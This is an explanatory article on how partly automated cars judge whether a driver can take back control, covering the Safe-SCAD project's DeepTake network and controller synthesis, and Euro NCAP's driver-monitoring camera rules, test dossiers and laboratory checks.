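Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads but need a person to drive the rest of the journey. When the car approaches roadworks or its motorway exit, it issues a *takeover request*. The driver, who may have been reading for half an hour, then has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing and start to drive. Some people do this quickly and well, while others are slow, or quick but clumsy. The same driver may manage it easily in the morning and badly late at night.

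The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the driver must always supervise the car. At Level 3 the driver can do something else but must respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 car may also issue requests, but it can stop safely by itself if nobody responds. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher explain in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) that people find it extremely hard to stay attentive while overseeing an automated system, and that even professional test drivers have had accidents.

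Their paper comes from Safe-SCAD, a project of the University of York, the University of Virginia and Carnegie Mellon University. According to the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, the team wanted to measure how aware drivers are of the road while the car drives itself, so that the car can hand back control safely. They built a learned component that predicts how a driver would respond to a request to take over, and a controller that uses the predictions to alert the driver or slow the car before any request is necessary.

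The first version is for *automated lane keeping systems*, which steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane. The United Nations adopted Regulation 157 for these systems in June 2020 with a top speed of 60 km/h, and an amendment in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must recognise every situation that requires a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, typically braking to a standstill in its lane. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault.

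### How long drivers take

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports that in Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with each manufacturer's mean falling between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

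These figures are all averages over groups of drivers. A study with a mean of three seconds may include a driver who took twelve, and that driver matters most when judging whether a ten-second limit is long enough. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported individual times ranging from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in a simulator experiment where drivers resumed control without any emergency.

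Much of this spread comes from the situation rather than the driver. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times when the situation was urgent, when the driver was not using a handheld device such as a phone, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. It also cites a study in which the request included a countdown and drivers took 19.8 seconds on average. Drivers who can see how much time they have left have little reason to hurry, and the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment had little reason to hurry either. Their times are therefore weak evidence that people would miss a ten-second limit if the car were sounding an alarm.

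Short takeover times can also mislead, because studies measure them to different endpoints. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite a mean of 0.87 seconds for drivers to brake, but 40 seconds to stabilise the car. A driver who brakes within a second may still know little about what is in the next lane.

Drivers show lasting differences even in the same situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues in which older drivers typically took longer than younger ones to take back control under the same conditions. Hakiminejad, Azimi and Gomero (2026) combined eye tracking, optical brain sensing and physiological measures in a proof of concept for personalised driver monitoring. Their preliminary analysis found that drivers differed from one another at rest and during tasks, and that how long they took to take control depended on the type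 of task.

To compare drivers with the regulation, a developer would need to know what share of them take more than ten seconds to take back control after the car's actual warnings, and whether the same people do so repeatedly. The developer can't work out either from an average of 2.72 seconds. Many cars nonetheless use fixed takeover requests, which generally assume the same takeover time for all drivers, as Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues point out in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, the project's practical guidance.

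### From heartbeat to warning

Safe-SCAD runs a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. In the prototype, eye-tracking glasses record where the driver looks and for how long, and smartwatch sensors measure heart rate and hand sweating. The car supplies its speed, its position in the lane and the angles of the steering wheel and pedals.

DeepTake, a neural network, uses these data to predict three things about what would happen if the car issued a request now: whether the driver would respond at all (*takeover intention*), how long the driver would take to resume control (*takeover time*), and how well the driver would then handle the car (*takeover quality*). A simple rule combines the predictions with the car's speed to give one of three attentiveness levels. Speed matters because a car covers 83 metres in five seconds at 60 km/h but 181 metres at 130 km/h.

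An *attentive* driver could respond in time even at the highest permitted speed. A *semi-attentive* driver is less ready, but the car can still alert them before anything drastic is necessary. If an *inattentive* driver doesn't become attentive again within a set limit, the car has to stop itself. Calinescu and colleagues cite a limit of 15 seconds from a British government consultation. (The regulation's ten seconds are the time allowed for responding to a request, not for becoming attentive again.) If DeepTake predicts no response, the driver counts as inattentive whatever the other predictions are.

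The controller acts when the level changes. It can turn on lights, sounds or vibrations, alone or together, and reduce speed. If the driver is still not attentive after a while, a timer triggers the controller again so it can try a different combination. Once the driver is attentive, the controller switches off the alerts and returns the car to normal speed. It cannot use every alert all the time, because frequent alarms startle and stress drivers.

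Calinescu and colleagues also planned a safeguard against the network's errors. The system would lower the attentiveness level when a driver's data fall outside the regions of DeepTake's input space where its predictions are robust. Another part of the project, still under development in 2021, used mathematical verification to find these regions. The safeguard would help with noisy sensors, but a robust prediction can still be wrong. If a driver's resting pulse is unusually low and the network classifies that as calm attention, small changes to the input may not change the mistaken prediction.

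### What the DeepTake study tested

Pakdamanian and colleagues trained and tested the network on data from a driving simulator. They recruited 20 people through the university, 11 women and 9 men, all aged 18 to 30 with at least a year's driving experience. None had used an automated vehicle before. The team excluded three because of lost biometric data and missing values, so the results come from 17 people.

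The simulator was simple, with a gaming steering wheel and a 30-inch monitor. Participants talked to the experimenter, used their phones, read articles on a tablet or solved arithmetic problems while the simulated car drove along a rural highway. Each participant had 45 takeover events over three sessions. The car warned of a real obstacle in 18 of them, gave a false alarm in 18, and failed to warn of an obstacle in nine. Participants took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel at once.

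For each event, the network received data from the preceding ten seconds, plus the driver's current activity, gender and answers to questionnaires about stress and workload. The team compared it with six other machine-learning models, the best of which was regularized greedy forest.

| Prediction | Possible answers | DeepTake's accuracy | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Takes over, does not take over | 96% | 92% |
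| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6–6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | Stays in the blocked lane, moves about one lane over, swerves too far | 83% | 82% |

It is unclear whether these accuracies hold for drivers who were absent from the training data. Pakdamanian and colleagues report dividing the labelled data at random, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. If they divided individual events rather than drivers, nearly every driver in the test set would also have supplied training examples. The network could then have learned the habits of those 17 people, and the test would measure how well it predicts another takeover by a driver it was trained on.

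Elsewhere the paper describes a ten-fold cross-validation, in which a developer divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the others. The researchers kept all of a driver's data in one part, because splitting it across parts could make the model look better than it is. This procedure does test the model on unseen drivers, one or two at a time. But they applied it to "training data", which they had already separated from the test data, and the paper does not make clear whether the three headline accuracies come from the cross-validation or from the separate test data. A manufacturer should therefore not quote 93% as the accuracy for a new customer.

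Seventeen people would be a small sample even with a clean split between training and test data. The paper's roughly two million observations are 2,560 successive readings from each of 765 events. If the network had worked for all 17 drivers without having seen them in training, it could still fail, at 95% confidence, for up to 16% of the population they came from, which includes no one over 30. The network could also reach an overall accuracy of 93% by being right nearly every time for sixteen drivers and wrong every time for the seventeenth.

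The three exclusions matter because researchers can leave out a participant whose sensors lose too much data, but a car has to deal with a driver whose watch is loose or whose glasses interfere with the eye tracker. If poor recordings are more common for some kinds of people, excluding those recordings removes part of the variation that a safety argument has to cover.

The time categories also fit the regulation poorly. Every takeover longer than 6.1 seconds falls into the slowest class, so the network puts a driver who needs seven seconds in the same class as one who needs fifteen, although only the first would meet a ten-second limit. A version with five classes had an average accuracy of 77%, and its slowest class also began at 6.1 seconds. Pakdamanian and colleagues say that a future version should predict the time as a number, which would require more data on how individuals vary.

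*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) models the time drivers take to press the button that switches the driving mode. The model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.68 seconds with a basic set of inputs. It fell to 0.62 seconds when the researchers added measures of the driver's awareness of the situation, and to 0.67 when they added measures of spare mental capacity instead. Errors of this size would be small against a limit of ten seconds, but they are averages and could hide a few drivers whose time the model badly underestimates.

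### A controller designed around average rates

For the planning step, Calinescu and colleagues model the driver, the alerts and the car as a *continuous-time Markov chain*, which moves between a fixed set of states at random times. This step does not use a neural network. Each possible move has a rate. If the rates out of a state add up to r per second, the probability of leaving it within t seconds is 1 − e^(−rt), and the average stay is 1/r seconds. The next move depends only on the present state, not on the time already spent there.

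A state consists of the driver's attentiveness level, which alerts are on, the speed setting and whether the controller is active. With three levels, two alerts and two speeds, there are 48 states. In 16 of these, the controller is active and the driver is less than fully attentive, so for each one the designer has to choose one of eight settings of alerts and speed. This gives 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers.

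A program called EvoChecker searches possible controllers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the better candidates. For each candidate, a *probabilistic model checker* calculates the expected nuisance to the driver, risk and progress over a journey. The search keeps controllers that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other candidate found improves on one of these measures without doing worse on another. In an example with a four-hour journey, the search took 99 seconds on a desktop computer. Designers can then decide how much nuisance to accept for a given reduction in risk.

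These calculations depend on the rates in the model. The rates for the controller's actions are easy to measure. If the controller takes half a second to act, for instance, its rate is two per second. The rates at which drivers lose and regain attention are much harder to obtain, because they are required for every combination of alerts and speed. There are six possible changes between the three levels of attention, so the eight combinations require up to 48 driver rates.

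Calinescu and colleagues suggest taking the rates from published studies, from experiments with the system, or from cars in use, through recorders like those that insurers already fit for new drivers. They note that existing experiments contain little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. Recorders could supply rates for a whole fleet or for one driver, and this choice greatly affects the safety argument.

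Suppose that a driver who has become inattentive recovers after a random time that follows the exponential distribution in the model, and that the car stops itself if this takes more than 15 seconds. If every driver averages 4 seconds, the share of episodes that exceed the limit is e^(−15/4), or 2.4%. Now suppose that half of all drivers average 2 seconds and the other half 6. The overall average is still 4 seconds, but the results are different. (These averages are invented for illustration.)

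| Drivers | Average recovery | Episodes over 15 s | Drivers with at least one stop in 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 4 s | 2.4% | 38% |
| Faster half | 2 s | 0.06% | 1% |
| Slower half | 6 s | 8.2% | 82% |
| Both halves together | 4 s | 4.1% | 42% |

A developer who used the fleet average would predict 24 stops per 1,000 episodes, but 41 would occur. More than 99% of these stops would happen to the slower half of drivers.

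The same assumption would also make the controller underestimate the remaining delay during an episode. With a single rate, a driver who has been inattentive for six seconds should need another four on average. In the mixed population, 88% of the people still inattentive after six seconds belong to the slower half, and the average remaining time is about 5.5 seconds. A long delay therefore suggests a slower driver, but a controller designed around one rate cannot use that evidence.

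The exponential distribution may understate the averaging error because it makes very short recoveries the most likely, although drivers need time to notice an alert, look up and understand the traffic. Suppose instead that recovery consists of these three steps in sequence, each exponentially distributed and each taking a third of the total time on average. If all drivers average 4 seconds, 0.1% of episodes exceed the limit. With the two halves, 1.0% do, which is ten times as many. Differences between drivers account for more of the long delays when each driver is more consistent.

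A developer who knows about the two groups can run the model once for each and require an acceptable result for both. Calinescu and colleagues mention two more general possibilities. A *personalised* controller would use rates measured on the individual driver, and the car could design a new one when those rates changed significantly. A *robust* controller would remain acceptable over a range of rates, such as those that give an average recovery time between 2 and 6 seconds, so it would not have to be matched to the driver.

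Estimating a driver's personal rate takes little data if drivers differ as much as in the illustration. For a driver in the slower half, nine exponentially distributed recovery times would average 6 seconds with a standard error of 2, which is usually enough to tell this driver from one who averages 2 seconds. But the car has no record of somebody who has just hired it, and a record from weekday mornings is weak evidence about the same driver at midnight. A robust controller avoids this difficulty but gives quick drivers alerts that they do not need.

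In 2021 Calinescu and colleagues left both approaches to future work. The University of York's summary of the project's main results describes the prototype, methods for measuring the network's uncertainty, and controllers that account for it. It lists no result on controllers that tolerate variation between drivers.

### Building the network's errors into the controller

The 2021 model treats the driver's attentiveness level as known, but the controller has only DeepTake's prediction of it. The project's later method, DeepDECS, addresses this problem. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) applies DeepDECS to a mobile robot and to drivers' attentiveness.

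The developer first runs the trained network on a test set and counts how often it gives each answer for each true class. Two additional checks group the answers by reliability. The first tests whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and the second tests whether the answer would stay the same under small changes to the input. The developer makes a separate table of error rates for each combination of check results, puts these rates into a discrete-time Markov model, and searches for controllers that respond to both the network's answer and the check results.

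If "attentive" answers were wrong 3% of the time when they passed both checks and 30% of the time when they failed both, the controller could leave the alerts off in the first case and sound a chime in the second. The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes a controller that can react confidently to trustworthy outputs and "conservatively" to the rest.

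Adding a check provably never makes the best available controller worse. If a check is useless, the measured error rates show this and the search ignores the check. If it is wrong every time, the controller can use the opposite of its result.

In the robot experiment, the network recognised 91% of the situations in which the robot was on a collision course and 78% of those in which it was not. Controllers designed as if the network were always right did not perform as calculated. Controllers that used both checks came closest to the results of perfect perception. The driver application used test data from a user study, and its aim was to find the best compromises between risk and nuisance.

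These guarantees depend on accurate error rates, so Calinescu and colleagues require a test set that represents the conditions in which the system will operate. For driver monitoring, the test set also has to represent the drivers. If the developer pools everyone's results, the tables give error rates for an average driver, just as the earlier model used an average recovery time. The model also applies the same probabilities at each step regardless of earlier errors, so it would underestimate repeated errors for a driver whose face or pulse the network persistently misreads.

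DeepDECS addresses *aleatory* uncertainty, the randomness that remains in the errors of a finished network. Ignorance about a kind of driver missing from the test is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data could reduce. For example, error rates measured on people under 30 may be different for 70-year-olds, but a table of those rates would not show this.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a newer version of the method, which redesigns the controller while the system is running. It measures the uncertainty of an updated network and uses the results to design a new controller, so that the system can adapt to a changing environment. The case study is a robot, which can soon detect whether it has hit something. The same approach would be harder with drivers, because a car can observe how a driver responds to a takeover request only when it issues one.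 A car that rarely needs help would collect this evidence slowly, and perhaps most slowly about the drivers who seldom use the system.

### Stopping in the lane

Calinescu and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that DeepTake's accuracies are sufficient for their purpose because the lane keeping system has to ensure safety whether or not the driver responds. If the network wrongly classes a driver as attentive, the car may omit an alert and the driver may then miss a takeover request, but the car will stop. If the network wrongly classes a driver as inattentive, the driver gets an unnecessary alert or a slower journey. On this view, better predictions mean fewer stops and less annoyance.

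The argument is reasonable for drivers who fail to respond. It does not extend to Level 2 cars, in which the driver is responsible for noticing the danger, so the paper leaves that application for later. Even at Level 3, the argument depends on the car detecting every situation it cannot handle.

Stopping also carries risk, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle for everyone behind it and the people inside may have no safe way out. Calinescu and colleagues give the manoeuvre its own positive risk value in their model and say that it should be a last resort. A safety case therefore needs an estimate of how often stops will happen, and the illustration shows how using an average recovery time can make that estimate too low. After repeated stops, some drivers might learn to respond to alerts without really paying attention, and others might come to rely on the car to stop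 if they fall asleep.

A driver who responds promptly but drives badly is a harder case for the argument. Once this driver takes control, the automated system stops driving and does not perform the minimum-risk manoeuvre. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite research in which takeover time and quality appeared to be independent, so a fast response does not guarantee a good one. DeepTake's predictions are also least accurate for quality, at 83%. The car would have to assess whether such a driver is ready before it gives up control, and an error could lead directly to a crash.

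## Cameras that judge whether a driver is attentive

Safe-SCAD's prototype used eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, which a carmaker cannot expect every customer to wear. Cars on sale typically use an infrared camera instead, either in the instrument panel or to one side in the central console. Software uses the images to estimate where the driver is looking and how far their eyes are open. If the driver seems distracted or asleep, the car warns them and prepares to brake earlier. Some cars also stop by themselves if the driver doesn't respond.

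The software can misjudge people because of the shape of their eyes, their sunglasses or the way they look around. Euro NCAP has therefore listed the drivers, coverings and behaviours that a system should handle, and manufacturers must cover the list to earn driver-monitoring points in a new car's safety rating. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes that the rating is voluntary. But these systems now count for much more of a car's score, with 25 points, up from two before 2026, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*.

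### From a face to a warning

The software usually uses neural networks to find the face and locate points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the eyelids. It uses these points to estimate the direction of the head and of the gaze, and the distance between the eyelids. It then compares the gaze with a map of the car's interior to work out whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or the touchscreen.

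The last step is usually a set of rules about time. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), issued in July, defines the driver's possible states as follows:

| State | What the system has to detect |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds, or another rule that the manufacturer proposes |
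| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone |
| Drowsiness | A level above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or an equivalent |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

Drowsiness is the hardest of these to define for a camera. On the Karolinska scale, people rate their own sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A camera cannot observe a rating, so the developer has to find visible signs that accompany higher ratings, such as longer blinks.

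The car's response depends on the driver's state. Once the driver has looked away for one second, the collision warning or automatic brakes must be ready to act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than they would for an attentive driver. At 80 km/h, the car travels 4.4 metres in that time. If the driver is unresponsive, the car must slow to a safe stop or to below 10 km/h while staying in a lane. Grover and Avery, in *Development of a Direct Driver Status Monitoring Assessment Scheme*, expect these changes to the safety systems to bring more benefit than the warnings.

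### Eyes, glasses and habits

A lasting difference between two people can look the same as a change in one of them. Euro NCAP's range for the eyelid opening of an awake, attentive driver is 6 to 12 millimetres. A driver whose eyes normally open to 12 millimetres may have an opening of only 6 when drowsy, the same as a fully awake driver at the bottom of the range.

Suppose the software treats any opening of 3 millimetres or less as closed, and low sun makes both drivers squint to half their usual eye opening. The 12-millimetre driver still has an opening of 6 millimetres, but the 6-millimetre driver's opening narrows to 3 millimetres. After three seconds, the software reports that the second driver is asleep.

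A better rule compares the eye's opening with that driver's normal opening. If "closed" means a fifth of normal or less, the limit is 2.4 millimetres for one driver and 1.2 for the other, and the rule classes neither as asleep in the sun. A half-millimetre measurement error still matters twice as much for the narrower eye, because its lids travel only 4.8 millimetres between normal and closed, compared with 9.6 for the wider eye.

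The car also has to learn what is normal for each driver. Euro NCAP allows up to ten minutes at the start of every journey for this before the system must detect drowsiness or other impairment. A driver who is already drowsy when they set off could give it a false baseline. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol SA Safe Driving* (2022) suggested that adapting to the individual could allow cars to intervene earlier without more false positives.

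How much sunglasses interfere with the camera depends on how much infrared light they let through, so a pair that looks dark to a passenger may be nearly transparent to the camera, and a lightly tinted pair may hide the eyes from it. A hat brim or long fringe can cover the eyes, and a mask hides the nose and mouth, which leaves fewer points for estimating the direction of the head. A hand on top of the steering wheel can completely block a camera in the instrument panel.

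People also differ in how they look around. Euro NCAP calls a look that begins with a head turn an "owl" movement and one made mainly with the eyes a "lizard" movement. Drivers tend to use their eyes alone for nearby targets and turn their heads for distant ones. A basic system that tracks only the head will therefore miss a driver who reads a phone by lowering their eyes. Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné, in *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment*, write that a system that can handle both extremes is believed to handle the mixtures between them too. That is plausible but needs testing, because the Mazda in the IIHS trials handled both ends of a range of clothing better than the middle.

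Drivers also differ widely in the rhythm of their glances. Grover and Avery cite research in which each driver alternated steadily between the road and another task, but the slowest driver's rhythm was three times slower than the fastest's. In the example rule from 2023 for short distraction, the count toward 10 seconds of looking away restarts whenever the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. A driver who alternates one second on the road with one second on the touchscreen reaches the limit after 19 seconds and gets a warning. A driver who alternates 2.5 seconds with 2.5 seconds also spends half the time looking away but never gets a warning, because every look at the road resets the count and no look away lasts 3 seconds.

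Signs of drowsiness vary the most. Palao and colleagues report that no single pattern repeats across individuals. A measure such as the percentage of time the eyes are closed works less well alone than combined with others, like blink length and frequency. Yawning and squinting can also cause false alarms.

### The drivers a system must cover

Euro NCAP requires a system to work over the "whole range" of each feature on its list. The driver features on that list have changed little since the first rules, which Euro NCAP's *Driver Status Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2023) set out for manufacturers.

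| Feature of the driver | 2023 rules | Rules applied from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 16–18 to 80 or over | 16–18 to 80 |
| Sex | All | Male and female |
| Stature | 5th-percentile woman to 95th-percentile man | The same, in all suitable seating positions |
| Skin | Types 1 to 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, from lightest to darkest | The same, or another suitable scale |
| Eyelid opening | 6 to 14 mm | 6 to 12 mm |

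The height range excludes the shortest 5% of women and the tallest 5% of men, or about 5% of drivers if half are women. The 2023 age range included drivers over 80, but the current one, read literally, excludes them. The lower limit for eyelid opening is still 6 millimetres, so the rules don't require a system to work for somebody whose eyes open only 5 millimetres.

Coverings and behaviours fall into three classes. The system must work despite some of them. For others, it may stop working but must notify the driver within ten seconds. For the rest, the manufacturer only has to describe any effect on performance.

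| Covering, condition or behaviour | 2023 rules | Rules applied from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Light, from about 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright day) | Must work | Must work |
| Glasses that let through over 70% of the camera's light | Must work | Must work, even with thick rims |
| Facial hair under 20 mm | Must work | Must work |
| Facial hair over 150 mm | Must tell the driver | Must work |
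| Protective face mask | Must tell the driver | Must work |
| Talking | Describe any effect | Must work |
| Sunglasses that let through under 15% | Must tell the driver | Must tell the driver |
| One hand at the top of the wheel | Must tell the driver | Must tell the driver |
| Hat, fringe over the eyes or thick eyelash make-up | Must tell the driver | Must tell the driver |
| Eating, laughing, singing, smoking or vaping, rubbing the eyes, sneezing | Describe any effect | Describe any effect |

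Long beards, masks and talking have moved into the strictest class, so the range has widened for people who wear a beard or mask every day. But the requirement to notify the driver has weakened. Under the 2023 rules it applied when the system was *degraded*, which Euro NCAP's *Driver Status Monitoring Spot Testing Guidance* (2023) defined as the complete loss of one part, such as eye tracking. It now applies only when the entire system is unavailable. If dark sunglasses block eye tracking but the car can still track the driver's head, the car no longer has to notify the driver. The driver may believe that the system can detect glances at a phone when it can detect only turns of the head.

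The time limits have also become stricter. In 2023 a microsleep was any eye closure of less than three seconds with loss of conscious control, and a system could take up to six seconds to classify a driver as asleep. The limits are now one to two seconds for a microsleep and three for sleep. Earlier detection reduces the time a sleeping driver has to drift out of the lane, but the software also has less time to tell a long squint from closed eyes.

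A driver whom the system misreads can do little about it. Euro NCAP does not let drivers adjust the sensitivity manually, since a careless driver could turn it down. Once a driver has acknowledged a distraction warning, the car may let them silence further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey, but not warnings about sleep. Somebody whose narrow eyes repeatedly trigger the sleep warning would have to switch the system off on every journey, because it must be on at the start of each one.

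The list omits some dimensions of variation. It has no entry for strabismus, where the two eyes point in different directions, for having only one eye, or for a stiff neck, which would force a driver to move their eyes where others turn their heads. "Face mask" means protective equipment for the airways and does not include a veil or a winter scarf. The list also omits the rhythm of a driver's glances, although Grover and Avery relied on research about it when they helped to design the scheme.

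### Who chose the range

Grover and Avery worked at Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by car insurers. They began with British accident records for 2018. Inattention and impairment of the kinds a monitoring system might address contributed to 14% of collisions and 26% of fatal ones. About half of these cases involved alcohol or drugs. The 2023 scheme gave no separate points for detecting alcohol or drugs, but the current one does.

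Grover and Avery found no published literature that was specific enough about how inattentive drivers behave, so they consulted a Euro NCAP working group with representatives of carmakers, parts suppliers and companies that sell driver-monitoring technology. These companies shared proprietary information that remains confidential, so Grover and Avery list the range of 6 to 14 millimetres for eyelids without showing how the group arrived at it. An outsider cannot tell what share of drivers fall below 6 millimetres, or whether the group chose that limit because few drivers do or because the cameras of the time could not handle smaller values.

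The makers of the systems know which faces cause trouble, but they also have an interest in a range that their products can meet. Lenné, who co-wrote the other account of the scheme, worked for Seeing Machines, which supplies such systems. Grover and Avery do not mention eye doctors or groups representing drivers among those they consulted. An eye doctor could have said how common a drooping eyelid is at 75, and whether it comes and goes during the day.

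Grover and Avery settled on a limit of three seconds and allowed one more if the manufacturer could justify it. A shorter limit would produce warnings that drivers see as unjustified, which might lead them to switch the system off, while a longer one would catch only the most extreme looks away. Because people's rhythms differ so much, any fixed limit is a compromise between them.

The three classes of coverings reflect how difficult the coverings are for a camera. Palao and colleagues explain that Euro NCAP wanted cars to protect drivers as much of the time as possible, whatever their physical features, while keeping the process manageable for manufacturers. Requiring the system to report failure is a reasonable compromise for a hat, which the driver can take off. It would be much less useful for eye shape, and Euro NCAP put all five features of the driver in the class where the system must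 work.

### What the manufacturer has to show

Euro NCAP has too many combinations of people, coverings and states to test them all itself, so the manufacturer sends it a *dossier* of evidence at least two months before testing begins. A laboratory then checks a sample of the claims.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), which Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving* page lists alongside the July 2026 rules, contains a template for this evidence. The template suggests how many people to include in distraction tests. All of its numbers are indicative, so a manufacturer can include more people.

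| Feature | Suggested number of people |
|---|---|
| Stature | 1 in the shortest 5%, 8 in the middle, 1 in the tallest 5% |
| Sex | 3 men, 3 women |
| Age | None under 18, 3 aged 18–30, 3 aged 31–55, 2 over 55 |
| Skin type | 2 each of types 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 |
| Eyelid opening | 1 each at 6–8 mm, 8–10 mm and over 10 mm |

About ten people could fill every category in the table. By the calculation given earlier for safety cases, a system that worked for ten randomly chosen drivers could still fail for up to 26% of the population, at 95% confidence. These ten are not a random sample either, because the manufacturer selects them to fill the categories. The one person with narrow eyes might have an eye opening of 7.9 millimetres, and a system that worked for that person could still fail for most drivers with an opening of 6 millimetres. The table does not require anyone close to 80 years old,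 and it suggests including no one under 18, although the required age range begins at 16 to 18.

The same people perform many tests, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The template suggests ten recordings for each place a driver might look, and 43 for each covering, such as a face mask. One person could supply all 43 by acting out each of the template's distraction scenarios once.

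Euro NCAP's 2023 guidance used a larger example, with 20 people and 860 recordings. Three of the 20 had an eyelid opening of 6 millimetres or less, one was 80 or older, and one had skin of type 5. Twenty is still a small number, but the guidance also asked manufacturers for the standard deviation of the detection rate across people as well as the average, and for a table of performance against every feature on the list. The 2025 template asks only for averages.

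The loss of the standard deviation matters because an average can hide a person for whom the system fails. For long looks away from the road at things unrelated to driving, the template suggests an average detection rate of 80%. A system could reach this by detecting 80% of such looks for each of ten people, or by detecting 89% for nine of them and none for the tenth. The standard deviation would be zero in the first case and about 28 percentage points in the second, which would immediately show a reviewer that something was wrong.

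The suggested rates are lower for other states, at 60% for phone use and only 40% for drowsiness, microsleep and sleep. If most of the missed episodes of sleep occur in the same drivers, those drivers have almost no protection. The template does not define how many people to test for drowsiness, where individuals differ most.

Passing does not depend on any of these rates, though it would have under a draft, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024). For a long look away with a turn of the head, for example, a system would have needed an average of 80% to earn most of the points and 90% to earn all of them. The next version, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025), only required manufacturers to report their rates. The rules therefore require a system to be "functional" for every driver in the range without specifying how often it has to be right. Even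 the draft would not have protected a minority of drivers, because its thresholds applied to averages across people.

### How often the alarm is false

The dossier also covers false alarms, which the manufacturer counts during ordinary driving. The template's suggested amount is 30 to 100 hours of driving by day and another 30 to 100 at night. If false alarms occur independently, T hours without one are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/T per hour, by the same reasoning as for the number of people tested.

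| Alarm | Suggested rate of false alarms | Hours without one needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Each type of distraction | 1 in 20 hours | 60 |
| Microsleep | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
| Sleep | 1 in 200 hours | 600 |
| Unresponsive driver | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |

Even 200 hours of driving is too little to confirm the suggested rates for microsleep, sleep and unresponsiveness. A false alarm for unresponsiveness is potentially the most dangerous of the three, because the car may begin braking to a stop in traffic even though the driver is healthy.

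The calculation is also too optimistic, because false alarms caused by a driver's face recur for that driver. The template suggests one person in each category for this part of the evidence, and three people could together fill every category.

An average of one false distraction warning every 20 hours would be tolerable if every driver received warnings at that rate. But the same average would result if one driver in a hundred received five false warnings an hour and the others none. That driver would probably switch the system off, and would then have no protection when distracted.

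### The laboratory's checks

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), also from July, describes how laboratories check the dossier. A test driver looks at the road for four seconds, then looks away or closes their eyes until the warning comes. The laboratory tests at least half of the gaze locations that the manufacturer claims to cover, excluding those that are part of driving, such as mirrors. Euro NCAP selects them at random, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for only a few.

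Much of the procedure is meant to make the test driver behave consistently. In early trials, Grover and Avery found that drivers took different times to move their gaze from the road to the target, and that the same driver slowed down after many repetitions. They added a camera at the target, set maximum times for the movement and had the engineers practise. The warning times then varied by only about 0.1 seconds either side of the average. The procedure now allows at most 0.48 seconds for a head turn and 0.16 seconds for an eye movement.

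This is a sensible way to compare two cars, but it works by removing differences between drivers that the cars will have to handle on the road. If the driver looked away slowly or hesitantly, the test would not be valid under the procedure. The 2023 version also required the driver to keep a consistent posture, neither relaxing nor sitting up. The July 2026 version relaxes this condition and requires only a natural posture.

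The treatment of coverings has changed more. Under the 2023 scheme, laboratories repeated tests with a cap, a hat, sunglasses and a face mask after finding that the system worked without them. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025) still had a separate section for coverings. In the July 2026 version, the driver wears one of these four coverings, chosen at random, in every warning and intervention test. A system that works only with a bare face will now probably fail at least one test. But when a system fails a test, the laboratory cannot tell from that result alone whether the covering, the direction of the driver's gaze or the driver's own face was responsible.

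The test driver's features can fall anywhere within the range. Palao and colleagues describe the driver as a qualified member of the laboratory's staff. If a system failed for one driver in five, a test with a single randomly chosen driver would miss the problem four times out of five. The tests also take place in even daylight, without driving towards or away from direct sun. Evidence about how a system handles narrow eyes, dark skin, old age or low sun will therefore usually come only from the manufacturer.

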